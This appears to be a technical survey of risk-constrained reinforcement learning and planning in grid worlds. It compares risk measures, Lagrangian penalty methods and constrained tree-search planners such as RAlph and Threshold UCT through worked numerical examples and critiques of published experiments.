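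The method trains three neural networks. The actor chooses the moves, and the value critic estimates *J*, the expected return from the current state. The value critic can learn from single steps because the value of a cell equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next cell. Most risk functions have no such recursion, so the third network, the risk critic, learns from longer stretches of experience. The method adds up recent rewards stored in a buffer to get a sample of *B*, subtracts the value critic's estimate of *J*, applies *f*, and trains the risk critic to predict the result from the state. When the predicted risk exceeds *D*, the penalty pushes the actor towards less risky moves.

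Di Castro and colleagues use the gambler's ruin, a classic problem in probability, to argue that the usual measures can mislead. A gambler wins or loses one dollar per round with equal probability and has to stop at zero. The risk is the probability of going bankrupt within *k* rounds. With *k* = 3, a gambler who starts with $1 goes bankrupt with probability 62.5%, and the variance of the winnings is 2. A gambler who starts with $4 cannot go bankrupt in three rounds, but the variance is 3. A limit on variance would therefore rule out the safe position before the dangerous one. Di Castro and colleagues think that limits on value at risk or CVaR are also unsuitable here. They simulate the game and fit a function to the relation between *B* − *J* and the probability of bankruptcy, a process they call risk-shaping. The function they fit, 1/(1 + *b*(*x* − *c*)²), has a single hump and is not convex.

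The example is a good argument against variance but not against CVaR. CVaR ranks the two gamblers wrongly only if the designer applies it to their winnings, which leave out their starting money. It ranks them correctly when applied to the money they have at the end, since the first gambler's worst outcomes leave nothing and the second never has less than $1. A measure that equals 1 for bankruptcy and 0 otherwise would work even better, because its average is exactly the probability of bankruptcy. The gamblers also make no decisions, so the example can't show that an agent would act better under the fitted function, which the grid tests don't use.

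### What the violation rates measure

The main test compares the three one-sided functions on the 500-cell grid where mines thin out from left to right. Each function gets 50 training runs of 1,000 episodes. Di Castro and colleagues report a violation rate, the fraction of times the agent broke its risk limit. They also report a success rate, because an agent could trivially keep to its limit by never trying to reach the goal. They plot both rates but don't give the numbers. With the square root, the agent broke its limit less often than with the other functions, but it also reached the goal less often. They conclude that non-coherent measures may help in some cases, because such measures force the agent to respect the constraint, even during training.

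None of the three functions gives a coherent risk measure, so the contrast with coherent measures doesn't hold. The absolute value comes closest, because it gives half the mean deviation, which Luo and colleagues class as a coherent measure of variability.

A more serious problem is that the violation rate doesn't count mines. A mine on this grid is a negative reward, so hitting a mine and missing a goal both lower the same return. If an agent hits the same five mines in every episode, its return always equals its mean, so its deviation risk is zero and it meets any limit. Another agent might avoid every mine but reach a goal, worth one point after discounting, in only 70% of episodes. Its return falls 0.7 short of its mean in the other 30%, so its absolute deviation is 0.21, more than twice the limit.

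The rates for the three functions aren't on the same scale either. Di Castro and colleagues rescale the limit to suit each function: √*D* for the square root, *D* for the absolute value and *D*² for the square. This puts the limits in matching units but doesn't make them equally strict. Take a policy whose return falls one point short of its mean in 10% of episodes:

| Function | Limit | Risk of this policy | Result | Highest allowed chance of falling one point short |
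|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.316 | 0.1 | Passes | 31.6% |
| Absolute value | 0.1 | 0.1 | Just passes | 10% |
| Square | 0.01 | 0.1 | Fails | 1% |

The order is the same for every policy. Let *X* be the shortfall, or zero if the return is at or above its mean. A standard inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{X}] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[X]} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[X]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[X^2] .$$

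Any policy that meets the squared limit therefore also meets the absolute limit, and any policy that meets the absolute limit also meets the square-root limit. If all three agents behaved identically, the square-root agent could not have a higher violation rate than the others, so its good result could be due entirely to its limit being easier to meet.

Keeping λ at 10 for all three functions skews the comparison further. A policy that falls 0.2 short in half of its episodes has a squared deviation of 0.02, which is double the squared limit of 0.01. The penalty for that excess is only 10 × 0.01² = 0.001 points, so the agent with the strictest limit can have almost no reason to respect it.

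The difference in success rates is better evidence that the function changed what the agents did, because success means the same thing for all three. To find out whether the square root makes agents safer, the experimenters would have to train agents with each function and compare their hits per episode.

A second experiment uses the same 50 mine layouts to test a shortcut that removes the risk critic. The shortcut replaces the penalty on the average risk, *g*(*R* − *D*), with a penalty on a single sample, *g*(*f*(*B* − *J*) − *D*). The paper introduces the shortcut as causing no loss in reward or risk, but its results section reports a clear deterioration in both. The results section is more likely to be right, because the shortcut changes the problem by penalising individual bad episodes even when the average risk is acceptable. With the absolute value, the policy in the table is exactly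 at its limit, so the original penalty is zero. Under the shortcut, each of its bad episodes exceeds the limit by 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 points, which averages 0.81 points over all episodes.

The paper reports no results on held-out layouts, so neither experiment shows whether any of these functions keeps an agent safe on an unfamiliar grid.

### More recent tests on grids

Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of variability in a small maze. Each move gives a reward of −1, except at one cell on the short route, where the reward is random and averages −1. An agent that maximizes only its average return should take the short route, and a risk-averse agent should take the slightly longer route around that cell. Learning was unstable with variance and one-sided variance because squaring makes the training signal very noisy. Agents trained with the other seven measures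 learned to take the long route. Mean deviation and the square root of the one-sided variance were among the steadiest measures across four kinds of randomness.

This supports Di Castro and colleagues' doubts about variance, though for a practical reason rather than a conceptual one. Of their three functions, it favours the absolute value, which is mean deviation up to a factor of two. However, the maze is an easy case for deviation measures because its risky cell is no worse than the others on average, whereas a mine lowers the average return as well as increasing the spread.

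An advantage of CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of trips, is that it reflects both the level and the spread of returns. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses a grid of 11 by 13 cells with a direct route of 8 steps and a safe detour of 26. The direct route crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of trips end in one. It still earns 20.4 points on average, while the detour always earns 14, so an agent that maximises its average return takes the direct route. These figures imply that an agent that maximises CVaR takes the detour for any α below about 0.65. Settings of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore give identical behaviour, so a grid with only two routes can show that an agent is cautious but not how finely its caution can be adjusted.

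*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar switch. A robot crosses slippery terrain, losing one point for each move and ten for each crater it enters. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6 it began to prefer a longer route to the goal.

Muni and colleagues apply CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode, which they call static risk. Many methods instead apply it again at every step, which is called nested risk and is easier to compute. Suppose a route has two cells, each with an independent 10% chance of a hit. The static CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes is 1.1 hits. The nested CVaR is 2, because it treats each 10% chance as a certain hit. On a longer route, nested risk can make an agent refuse crossings well within the limit its designer intended. Static risk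 avoids this, but the agent has to track how much harm it has already done, since its best move can depend on that total.

Only one family of measures, apart from the plain mean, allows an exact step-by-step calculation without this extra memory. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, cite earlier proofs that this is the entropic risk,

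$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}] ,$$

where a larger β puts more weight on rare, large costs. With β = 0.1, policies A and B score 0.105 and 0.129. With β = 1, they score 0.16 and 1.37. Entropic risk isn't coherent, and its parameter is hard to interpret, because a value of β doesn't tell an owner how often to expect a hit or how many. Practitioners therefore tend to prefer value at risk and CVaR. Marthe and colleagues offer a compromise: compute the best policies for all values of β, of which there are only finitely many, and pick the one that does best on the measure the owner understands.

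*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) extends entropic risk to goals that are not a sum of rewards. In a general-utility problem, the score depends on how often the agent visits each state, so the designer can ask for even coverage of a grid, for example. The best move may depend on the whole history, and the paper uses a tree search that simulates many possible futures before each move.

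On a 10 by 10 grid, the agent had to visit the cells as evenly as possible, but it could get stuck in cells with difficult terrain. Over 128 runs, raising β from 0.001 to 1,000 cut the worst cost from 0.93 to 0.48 and raised the average from 0.167 to 0.30, because the cautious agent headed for a corner and avoided the difficult cells. On another grid, the agent had to fetch two resources while avoiding enemies. With β = 8, the enemies never defeated it, but in 82% of runs it came back with nothing or with only the less important resource. Because entropic risk is an objective here and has no budget, the designer has to try different values of β to find out how much of the task the agent will give up.

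Discounting can also distort any of these measures because it favours delaying harm, as on the sloping grid. In a third task on the 10 by 10 grid, the agent had to imitate another agent's path, and the most cautious version kept almost entirely to normal terrain for the first 40 steps before entering difficult cells. Santos and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which gives less weight to getting stuck late in an episode. In the tests by Muni and colleagues, crater entries also count less the later they happen. Tetteh and Fleming avoid this in their evaluation by adding up harm without discounting.

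## How do agents keep within a risk limit?

An agent that has a map of the mines, or a simulator that behaves like the real grid, can find out what a dangerous move leads to without making it. It still has to find the policy that earns the most points within its risk limit. On the 7 × 5 grid from the beginning, with a risk limit of 0.1, it can stay put (no risk, no points), go straight through (risk 0.2, 5.6 points), go around the top (risk 0.06, 1.28 points), or choose among these policies at random.

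### Searching for the right penalty

Geibel and Wysotzki combine return and risk into a single score. For a weight ξ, the agent maximises

$$V_\xi(x) = \xi\, V(x) - \rho(x) ,$$

where *V*(*x*) is the expected return from cell *x* and ρ(*x*) is the probability of ending up on a mine. Training begins with ξ = 0, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can. If even that policy breaks the limit, the agent knows that the limit is too strict. Otherwise the method raises ξ in small steps and lets the agent relearn after each one. It stops when the risk in some cell passes the limit. The agent learns from simulated moves, so it doesn't need to know the slip probabilities.

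The test uses a 6 × 6 grid with 11 mines, which fill the left column and the bottom row. One goal lies diagonally next to the mined corner, and the other is in the opposite corner. The agent slips on 21% of its moves. A goal is worth one point, the discount factor is 0.9, and the risk may not exceed 0.13 from any starting cell.

The safest policy meets the limit everywhere and has an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value scores 0.46 but breaks the limit in two cells. Both cells lie beside the mines, three moves from the nearer goal and five from the safer one. The method stopped at ξ = 0.64 with an intermediate policy that meets the limit everywhere. On this grid, even the safest policy scores only 4% below the highest value.

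Maximising ξ*V* − ρ is the same as maximising *V* − ρ/ξ, so the weight amounts to a mine penalty of 1/ξ. This holds exactly only if return and risk have the same discount factor, but Geibel and Wysotzki also ran a version where they do, and it produced the same policy. At ξ = 0.64 the penalty is about 1.6 points. The method therefore tunes the mine penalty automatically, and it fails in the same cases as manual tuning. On the 7 × 5 grid, no penalty makes the detour the best plan. As ξ rises and the penalty falls below 28 points, the agent switches from staying put to going straight, and the risk jumps from 0 to 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, the method would leave the agent at the start, although the detour is within the limit and earns points.

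### A price on risk

The more common approach treats the penalty as a price that can move both ways. For a budget δ, it works with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c] - \delta\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 ,$$

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent looks for the policy that maximises *L* at the current price. The training program then measures that policy's average cost and adjusts the price:

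$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c] - \delta)\big) ,$$

with a small step size α. While the agent is over budget, the price rises and risky moves become less attractive. While it is under budget, the price falls.

On the 7 × 5 grid, the penalty on risk settles near 28, but the policy keeps switching between two plans. When the penalty is just below 28, the agent goes straight, which is 0.1 over the risk limit, so the penalty rises. When the penalty is just above 28, the agent stays put, which is 0.1 under the limit, so the penalty falls. Averaged over training, the agent follows each plan half the time and its risk is exactly 0.1. But if a designer stops training at an arbitrary moment, the resulting agent either takes twice the allowed risk or never moves.

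The best policy at this budget is the coin toss described earlier, which earns 2.8 points on average. The Lagrangian at λ = 28 is also 2.8, so the method finds the right value, but the designer has to add the coin toss separately to get a policy that achieves it.

A penalty weight is also tied to one risk limit, so an owner who changes the limit may have to retrain the agent. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by drawing a new risk limit between 0 and 30 for each training episode, so the owner can set the limit after training. On simulated robots with a speed limit, it did slightly better than the best of several baselines, which included Lagrangian methods.

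### When the map is small enough to solve exactly

With a full map and few enough states, a planner can enforce the risk limit without setting a penalty for risk. It can use a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, to work out how often the agent should take each action in each state. The risk limit is one of the constraints. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) computes an exact optimum this way on a grid with unsafe cells, with a reward of 4.162 and a cost of 0.692, equal to the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki note that with a single limit and equal discount factors, some optimal policy chooses randomly between actions in at most one state.

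A simple crossing of a 500-cell grid has about 500 states, so this method solves it easily. Tasks are harder when the agent must also remember things. For example, if it collects pieces of gold that disappear once taken, each piece doubles the number of states. A 25 × 25 map with 50 pieces has 625 × 2⁵⁰ states, or about 7 × 10¹⁷. Most recent work on the largest grids uses tree search. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) returns to weighted sums of objectives to plan under constraints.

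### Tree search and its blind spot

Monte Carlo tree search plans only from the agent's current position. Before each real move, it runs many simulations and stores the results in a tree whose branches are actions and their outcomes. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) describes the four steps of each simulation. The search follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new branch, estimates the value of the position it leads to (often by playing random moves to the end), and updates the average values of the branches it followed. After these simulations, the agent makes one real move and the search starts again from the agent's new position.

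The usual rule for choosing branches is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. It picks the action *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} ,$$

where *Q* is the average reward so far, *N*(*s*) counts visits to the state, and *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often the search has tried the action. The constant *C* is often √2 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the search has visited a cell 100 times. An action with an average of 0.7 after 80 tries scores 1.04, and one with an average of 0.3 after 10 tries scores 1.26, so the search looks at the neglected action next.

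This formula does not include cost. An obvious fix is to block every action whose estimated cost is over the limit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) use this as their baseline in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* and expect it to be too cautious, because a noisy estimate can block an acceptable action. It also prevents the agent from choosing randomly between an action over the limit and one under it. On the 7 × 5 grid, it would block the straight route and leave only the detour, which has less than half the return of the coin toss.

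### A linear program over the tree

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) keeps the linear program but applies it only to the part of the future that its planner has explored. The planner, RAMCP (risk-aware partially observable Monte Carlo planning), limits the probability that the return falls below a threshold. It first searches for high returns, ignoring the limit, while keeping an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk. This bound starts at 1 and falls as the search finds more ways to reach the threshold. The linear program then picks the action probabilities that give the highest expected return within the limit.

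If the bound is still above the limit when time runs out, RAMCP chooses the action with the least risk. It can also report that it has not guaranteed the risk is within the limit, in case the owner would rather cancel the trip.

The program can score far higher than a deterministic policy because it can randomise. In one maze, where the robot could sense nearby walls but not its exact position, the randomised policy averaged 1,166.8 points at a risk limit of 0.41, compared with 645.0 for the deterministic one. In a smaller maze with a limit of 0.3, the randomised policy averaged 695.8 and the deterministic one 107.5. This advantage comes from averaging riskier choices with safer ones, so an owner who needs every trip to be within the limit can't use it.

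Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, add learning. Their planner, RAlph, follows the design of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that guides its tree search with learned predictions. For each state, RAlph's predictor estimates the future payoff, the future risk and which actions look promising. The linear program is

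$$\max \sum_{h} x_h\,\big(G_h + \gamma^{|h|} v_h\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_h x_h\, r_h \le \Delta .$$

The sums run over the leaves *h* of the tree, which are the ends of its explored branches, and *x_h* is the probability that the agent reaches *h*. *G_h* is the return collected on the way to *h*, |*h*| is the number of moves, *v_h* and *r_h* are the predicted payoff and risk from *h* onward, and Δ is the risk limit. Further constraints keep the probabilities consistent. For example, if an action has two equally likely outcomes, each receives half of the action's probability.

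The paper gives a small example with a risk limit of 0.6. The agent can dash, which earns one point but kills it half the time, or retreat, which earns nothing. The predictor estimates a survivor's future risk at 0.4, its future payoff at 1, and the risk of retreating at 0.1. Dashing has an estimated risk of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is over the limit. If the agent dashes with probability *x*, its risk is 0.7*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*). This reaches 0.6 at *x* = 5/6, so the program sets the probability of dashing to that value.

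### How much risk is left after a lucky escape?

Because these planners make a new plan after every move, they also need a new limit after every move. Suppose that the agent does dash, with the same limit of 0.6, and survives. If *r* is its risk from then on, the total risk as seen from the start is

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times r \le 0.6 ,$$

so *r* can be at most 0.2. Brázdil and colleagues therefore lower the limit from 0.6 to 0.2, even though nothing bad has happened to this agent.

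If 100 robots make the same choice, the limit allows the owner to lose 60 of them. The dash destroys 50, so the owner may lose only ten of the 50 survivors, or one in five.

A planner that left the limit at 0.6 would break it without ever seeing a violation. A survivor could dash again, because a 50% risk is below 60%, and then again after that. Two dashes destroy 75% of the robots and three destroy 87.5%. In general, if an action leads to outcome *s* with probability *p_s*, and the agent's risk after that outcome is *r_s*, the limit after outcome *t* should be

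$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta - \sum_{s \ne t} p_s\, r_s}{p_t} .$$

This formula depends on how much risk the agent would have taken after the outcomes that didn't happen. RAlph assumes the lowest possible risk, which can allow the agent too much. Suppose the limit is 20% and an action has two equally likely outcomes, after each of which the agent can either stop safely or take a 40% risk for a reward. After either outcome, RAlph assumes that the agent would have stopped safely after the other, so it allows a 40% risk. The agent then takes that risk whichever outcome occurs, which makes its overall risk twice the limit.

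### A price inside the tree

Lee and colleagues' CC-POMCP (cost-constrained partially observable Monte Carlo planning) uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, within the search. The planner tracks the average reward *Q_R* and average cost *Q_C* of each branch, and picks actions by *Q_R* − λ*Q_C* plus the usual bonus for rarely tried actions. After every simulation, λ rises if the estimated cost at the root is over the limit and falls if it is under. When several actions score almost equally at the current λ, a small linear program sets the probability of choosing each one so that the average cost meets the limit. The planner needs only a simulator.

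The search needs its penalty for risk to settle quickly because it uses only one penalty at a time. The simulations explore overly cautious plans while the penalty is too high and overly risky ones while it is too low. Kurečka and colleagues attribute much of the planner's poor performance in their tests to slow convergence.

They also show that CC-POMCP can break a limit that it could have kept. In their example, the limit is 0.5, and an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. In the first, a cost of 1 is unavoidable, and in the second, the agent can take on cost in exchange for reward. The first state uses up the whole limit (½ × 1 = 0.5), so the agent should take on no cost in the second. But CC-POMCP leaves the limit at 0.5 in both states, so the agent takes on a cost of 0.5 in the second, and the expected total is 0.75 (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5). Lee and colleagues name the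 right quantity, the expected cost of the branch that the agent has entered, but the update in their pseudocode uses a simpler formula that ignores the outcome.

### Keeping the whole trade-off curve

Threshold UCT, the planner of Kurečka and colleagues, stores a Pareto curve for each branch of its tree instead of putting a penalty on cost. The curve shows the highest payoff the agent can expect at each level of cost. On the 7 × 5 grid, the curve at the start is a straight line from staying put (cost 0, payoff 0) to going straight (cost 0.2, payoff 5.6). The detour (cost 0.06, payoff 1.28) is not on the curve because the line reaches a payoff of 1.68 at the same cost.

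The search builds the curves by working back from the ends of the branches. Where the next step is random, it adds up the outcomes' curves, weighted by their probabilities. Where the agent chooses, it takes the best of the actions' curves and the mixtures between them. If the simulator doesn't provide the probabilities, the planner estimates them from how often each outcome has occurred.

To choose a move, the planner finds the corners of the curve on either side of its limit, with costs *c_l* below and *c_h* above. It takes the riskier action with probability

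$$\sigma_h = \frac{\Delta - c_l}{c_h - c_l} ,$$

which makes the expected cost exactly Δ. With a limit of 0.1 on the example grid, that is (0.1 − 0)/(0.2 − 0) = ½, so the planner arrives at the coin toss on its own. If every option is over the limit, it takes the action with the lowest cost. If every option is under, it takes the one with the highest payoff.

The limit then changes twice. After the coin toss, it becomes 0.2 if the agent is going straight and 0 if it is staying put. If the limit remained at 0.1, the agent would toss another coin at the next step and be too cautious. After the move, the new limit is the risk the planner had assigned to the outcome that occurred. If the limit is higher than the plan can use, the planner divides the surplus among the possible outcomes, in case it underestimated the risk.

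Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy can meet the limit, then with enough simulations per move, the expected cost won't exceed the limit by more than a margin the user chooses, however small. The proof doesn't show how many simulations are enough or guarantee the best payoff.

### RAlph on four mazes

Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with a version of RAMCP that they adapted to count entries into failure states. A robot in a maze moves forward or turns, pays a small penalty for each step, and collects gold. Entering a trap carries a small chance of destroying the robot. The four mazes measure 2 × 3, 3 × 5, 5 × 8 and 5 × 5 cells. The last has the most states because each piece of gold doubles the number. With 25 cells, four headings and 16 pieces, there would be 6,553,600 states, which is the number the paper reports. Each planner had an hour to complete 1,000 episodes.

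| Maze | States | Risk limit | RAlph: payoff | RAlph: risk | RAMCP: payoff | RAMCP: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 46.8 | 0.094 | 30.8 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.1 | 65.8 | 0.075 | Timed out | Timed out |
| 3 | 1,136 | 0.1 | 281.7 | 0.001 | 93.2 | 0.649 |
| 4 | 6,553,600 | 0.1 | 1,311.1 | 0.062 | Timed out | Timed out |

RAlph stayed within its limit on all four mazes, so its generous budget update did no visible harm here. RAMCP destroyed the robot in 65% of its runs on the third maze, and giving it five times as many simulations per move lowered this only to 41%. Brázdil and colleagues think RAMCP is too slow to find a good plan in the time available.

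RAlph doesn't always find the best policy either. On the fourth maze, it earned 1,276 points with no risk limit, fewer than with a limit of 0.1. Removing a limit can't make the best possible policy worse, so the unrestricted search must have missed it. Brázdil and colleagues observe that RAlph explores far fewer states under a strict limit, and can find a good solution faster if the risky routes are poor anyway.

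In another small maze with a risk limit of zero, the robot can't drive directly towards the gold, because a sideways slip would put it in a trap. RAlph needed some tuning to find a policy in which the robot circles through four safe cells until a slip pushes it past the danger.

In these tests, RAlph trained on the same maze it later solved. Its predictor was a table with one entry per state, so nothing it learned could carry over to a new layout.

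### Threshold UCT on 192 maps

Kurečka and colleagues tested their planner on the 128 small maps with five pieces of gold and the 64 large maps with 50 described earlier. In the Avoid task, stepping onto a trap destroys the robot with a set probability. Destruction adds a cost of 1 and ends the run. In SoftAvoid, every step onto a trap adds a cost equal to that probability, and the run continues. A single step onto a trap has the same average cost in both tasks, but the robot can be destroyed only in Avoid.

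They ran each planner 300 times on every combination of map and settings. They count a combination as satisfied in the strict sense if the average cost over the 300 runs is within the risk limit. They count it as satisfied in a weaker sense if a statistical test at the 5% level can rule out that the true expected cost exceeds the limit by more than 0.05. The table gives the share of combinations satisfied at the longest time limit, with the strict result first.

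| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 78% / 87% | 59% / 64% | 69% / 79% |
| Avoid, large maps | 76% / 94% | 77% / 94% | 40% / 59% |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 96% / 99% | 92% / 97% | 70% / 90% |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 81% / 100% | 91% / 100% | 52% / 67% |
| Manhattan | 75% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 25% / 45% |

Some risk limits may be impossible to meet on some grids. For example, if there is one trap above the start and another to its left, every move from the start is risky for a robot that can slip sideways, so no planner can meet a limit of zero.

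On the large SoftAvoid maps and in Manhattan, CC-POMCP has the best strict results, but only because it took so few risks. Kurečka and colleagues compared payoffs on the combinations where both planners passed the weaker test, and found CC-POMCP too cautious throughout. When RAMCP passed, its payoffs were usually close to those of Threshold UCT, but it passed much less often. On large maps with a limit above zero, it passed on at most half of the combinations. In some cases its limit grew after an update until it in effect no longer constrained the planner.

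A planner that uses its whole risk budget can also fail the strict test by chance. If its true expected cost is exactly at the limit, its average cost over 300 runs will exceed the limit about half the time. This may explain why Threshold UCT's result on the strict test fell from 86% to 81% on the large SoftAvoid maps as its planning time increased, while its result on the weaker test stayed at 100%.

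All three planners ran in the same software framework, and Kurečka and colleagues chose the exploration constant that worked best for CC-POMCP and RAMCP. Threshold UCT also ran fewer simulations on the grids because updating whole curves takes longer. On the small Avoid maps with the middle time limit, it ran 324 simulations per move, compared with 954 for CC-POMCP and 2,580 for RAMCP.

### What a slack of 0.05 allows

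In Avoid, a cost of 1 means a destroyed robot, so the slack lets a planner lose more robots than the limit allows. With a limit of zero, a planner can lose nine robots in 300 runs (3%) and still pass the weaker test, but it fails if it loses ten.

The slack matters most on the large maps, where a trap is fatal only 2% of the time. An agent that deliberately steps on one trap in every run always breaks a limit of zero, but it would lose about six robots in 300 runs and pass the weaker test more than nine times out of ten.

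In SoftAvoid on the same maps, a slack of 0.05 corresponds to two and a half steps onto traps per run, which may be acceptable if traps only cause wear. If traps are fatal, the strict results are the safer guide. In Avoid, Threshold UCT met the strict test in only about three quarters of combinations.

### Manhattan

The third task replaces the grid with a street map of midtown Manhattan that has 250 junctions and about 10²¹ states. Travel times follow a random model based on real traffic data. Eight locations request maintenance from time to time, and the agent can accept or decline each request. It earns one point for reaching a job it has accepted and incurs a cost of 0.1 if it arrives late.

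In the street task, Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much reward as CC-POMCP. CC-POMCP stayed within its risk limit by declining almost every request, much as a grid-world agent can avoid mines by never leaving the start.

The weaker test is lenient here too. Its slack of 0.05 corresponds to half a late arrival per run, and a quarter of the combinations on which Threshold UCT passed this test had an average cost above the actual limit.

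### Newer planners

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) presents CVaR-MCTS, a planner that limits the average cost of the worst runs, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the average over all runs. It works much like CC-POMCP, except that the multiplier penalizes CVaR. A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated risk. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so the planner is most conservative where it has the least data.

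Both planners ran on a random grid where entering a hazard cell counts as one hit. The limit was an average of five hits in the worst tenth of runs, which is loose for a horizon of 25 steps. Both planners got below it within 2,000 episodes, but ordinary tree search never did.

In four simulated driving tasks, W-MCTS had the highest rewards and the lowest tail costs of seven methods. It is less clear whether it kept to the risk limit, which was 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20-step horizon. The reported tail costs range from 0.24 to 0.79, so every method, including ordinary tree search, met the limit if these figures are totals, but none did if they are averages per step.

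The baselines include no method named Threshold UCT. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that prunes branches above a hard cost cap. This description doesn't match the trade-off curves and mixed actions in the original Threshold UCT paper. Zhang and colleagues' own budget update subtracts an action's estimated tail cost whatever the outcome, so Kurečka and colleagues' objection to CC-POMCP seems to apply to it too.

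*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) classifies both CVaR-MCTS and Threshold UCT as planners for constrained problems. Its own method optimises entropic risk and does not impose a risk limit.

Zhang and colleagues give a figure for how much search is enough, which the proof for Threshold UCT lacks. For a single cost and the worst tenth of runs, suppose the estimated tail cost is within the limit and the search has visited every internal branching point of the tree about 148,000 times. Their theorem then guarantees with 95% confidence that the true tail cost is at most 0.1 above the limit. On the large grids, Threshold UCT ran about 1,000 simulations per move in total.

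## What changes when the agent cannot see the mines?

When the agent has no map, any cell it has not tested may hold a mine. Planning therefore cannot find a route that is certain to be clear, and the agent has to decide how much risk a crossing is worth.

### How far can an agent walk blind?

Suppose each cell holds a mine with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never slips. Without a sensor, it survives a route over *n* untested cells with probability

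$$(1-p)^n .$$

At a mine density of 0.02, entering five untested cells carries a total risk of 9.6% and entering six carries 11.4%, so a 10% risk limit allows five. At a density of 0.2, entering even one exceeds the limit. Crossing an 8 × 8 grid between opposite corners requires the agent to enter at least 13 untested cells, which stays within the limit only if the density is below about 0.008, or about half a mine per grid.

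When the agent cannot see the mines and doesn't know of any area where they are more common, every untested cell carries the same risk. The agent can then lower its risk only by crossing fewer untested cells. A detour often lowers the risk on a known map, but here it raises the risk unless it goes through cells the agent has already crossed safely.

### What a detector adds

An agent that cannot see the mines might have a detector that catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of clear cells. If one cell in five holds a mine, then 100 cells contain 20 mines, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags eight of the 80 clear cells. So 18 of the 26 flagged cells hold mines, as do two of the 74 unflagged cells.

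| Readings on a cell | Chance of a mine | Such cells allowed under a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 |
| One alarm | 0.69 | 0 |
| One silence | 0.027 | 3 |
| Two silences | 0.003 | 34 |

The last row assumes that the two readings fail independently. If the detector can't pick up plastic mines, for instance, it will miss the same mine on both passes, so a second negative reading adds very little evidence that the cell is safe.

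The same calculation works for any sensor. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, give the general rule for updating a belief *Q* after an action *a* and an observation *o*:

$$Q'(s') \propto O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,Q(s) .$$

The sum uses the transition probabilities *T* to predict which state *s*′ the action leads to. The factor *O* is the probability of seeing *o* in that state, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the mines don't move, the sum changes only the agent's predicted position, and everything the agent learns about the mines comes from *O*.

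When mines are independent and each reading concerns one cell, the agent can store its belief as one probability per cell. A breeze or a Minesweeper count concerns several cells, so it makes their probabilities depend on each other. If exactly one of two cells holds a mine, for example, learning that one is safe means the other is mined. To represent its belief exactly, the agent then needs a probability for every possible layout, and an 8 × 8 grid with 62 unknown cells has 2⁶² layouts, or about 5 × 10¹⁸.

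Using the detector also takes time or fuel, and that is worth spending only if the reading can change what the agent does. Suppose a wall has two gaps, each of which holds a mine with probability 0.2, and the agent has to go through one of them. Without the detector its risk is 0.2. If it scans the first gap, goes through on silence and otherwise takes the second gap unscanned, its risk is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.072 ,$$

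which is within a limit of 0.1. Scanning the second gap as well adds nothing, because after an alarm at the first gap the agent can't do better than take the second, whatever the detector shows there. The second scan becomes useful if the agent is allowed to turn back. An agent that turns back when both gaps set off the alarm still crosses in 93% of runs, and its total risk falls to 2.5%.

### Fatal mines teach the agent nothing

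If hitting a mine destroys the agent, it can't learn from a hit during an episode, and its experience so far in the episode consists only of safe steps. If the mines are also placed independently and their density is known, the agent learns nothing about the next cell from those steps.

When the mine density is unknown, each safe step lowers the agent's estimate of the risk. If the agent initially treats every density from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *k* safe steps it estimates the risk of the next step at 1/(*k* + 2). This estimate falls to 10% after eight safe steps, but under the agent's initial belief, the chance of surviving those eight steps was only one in nine.

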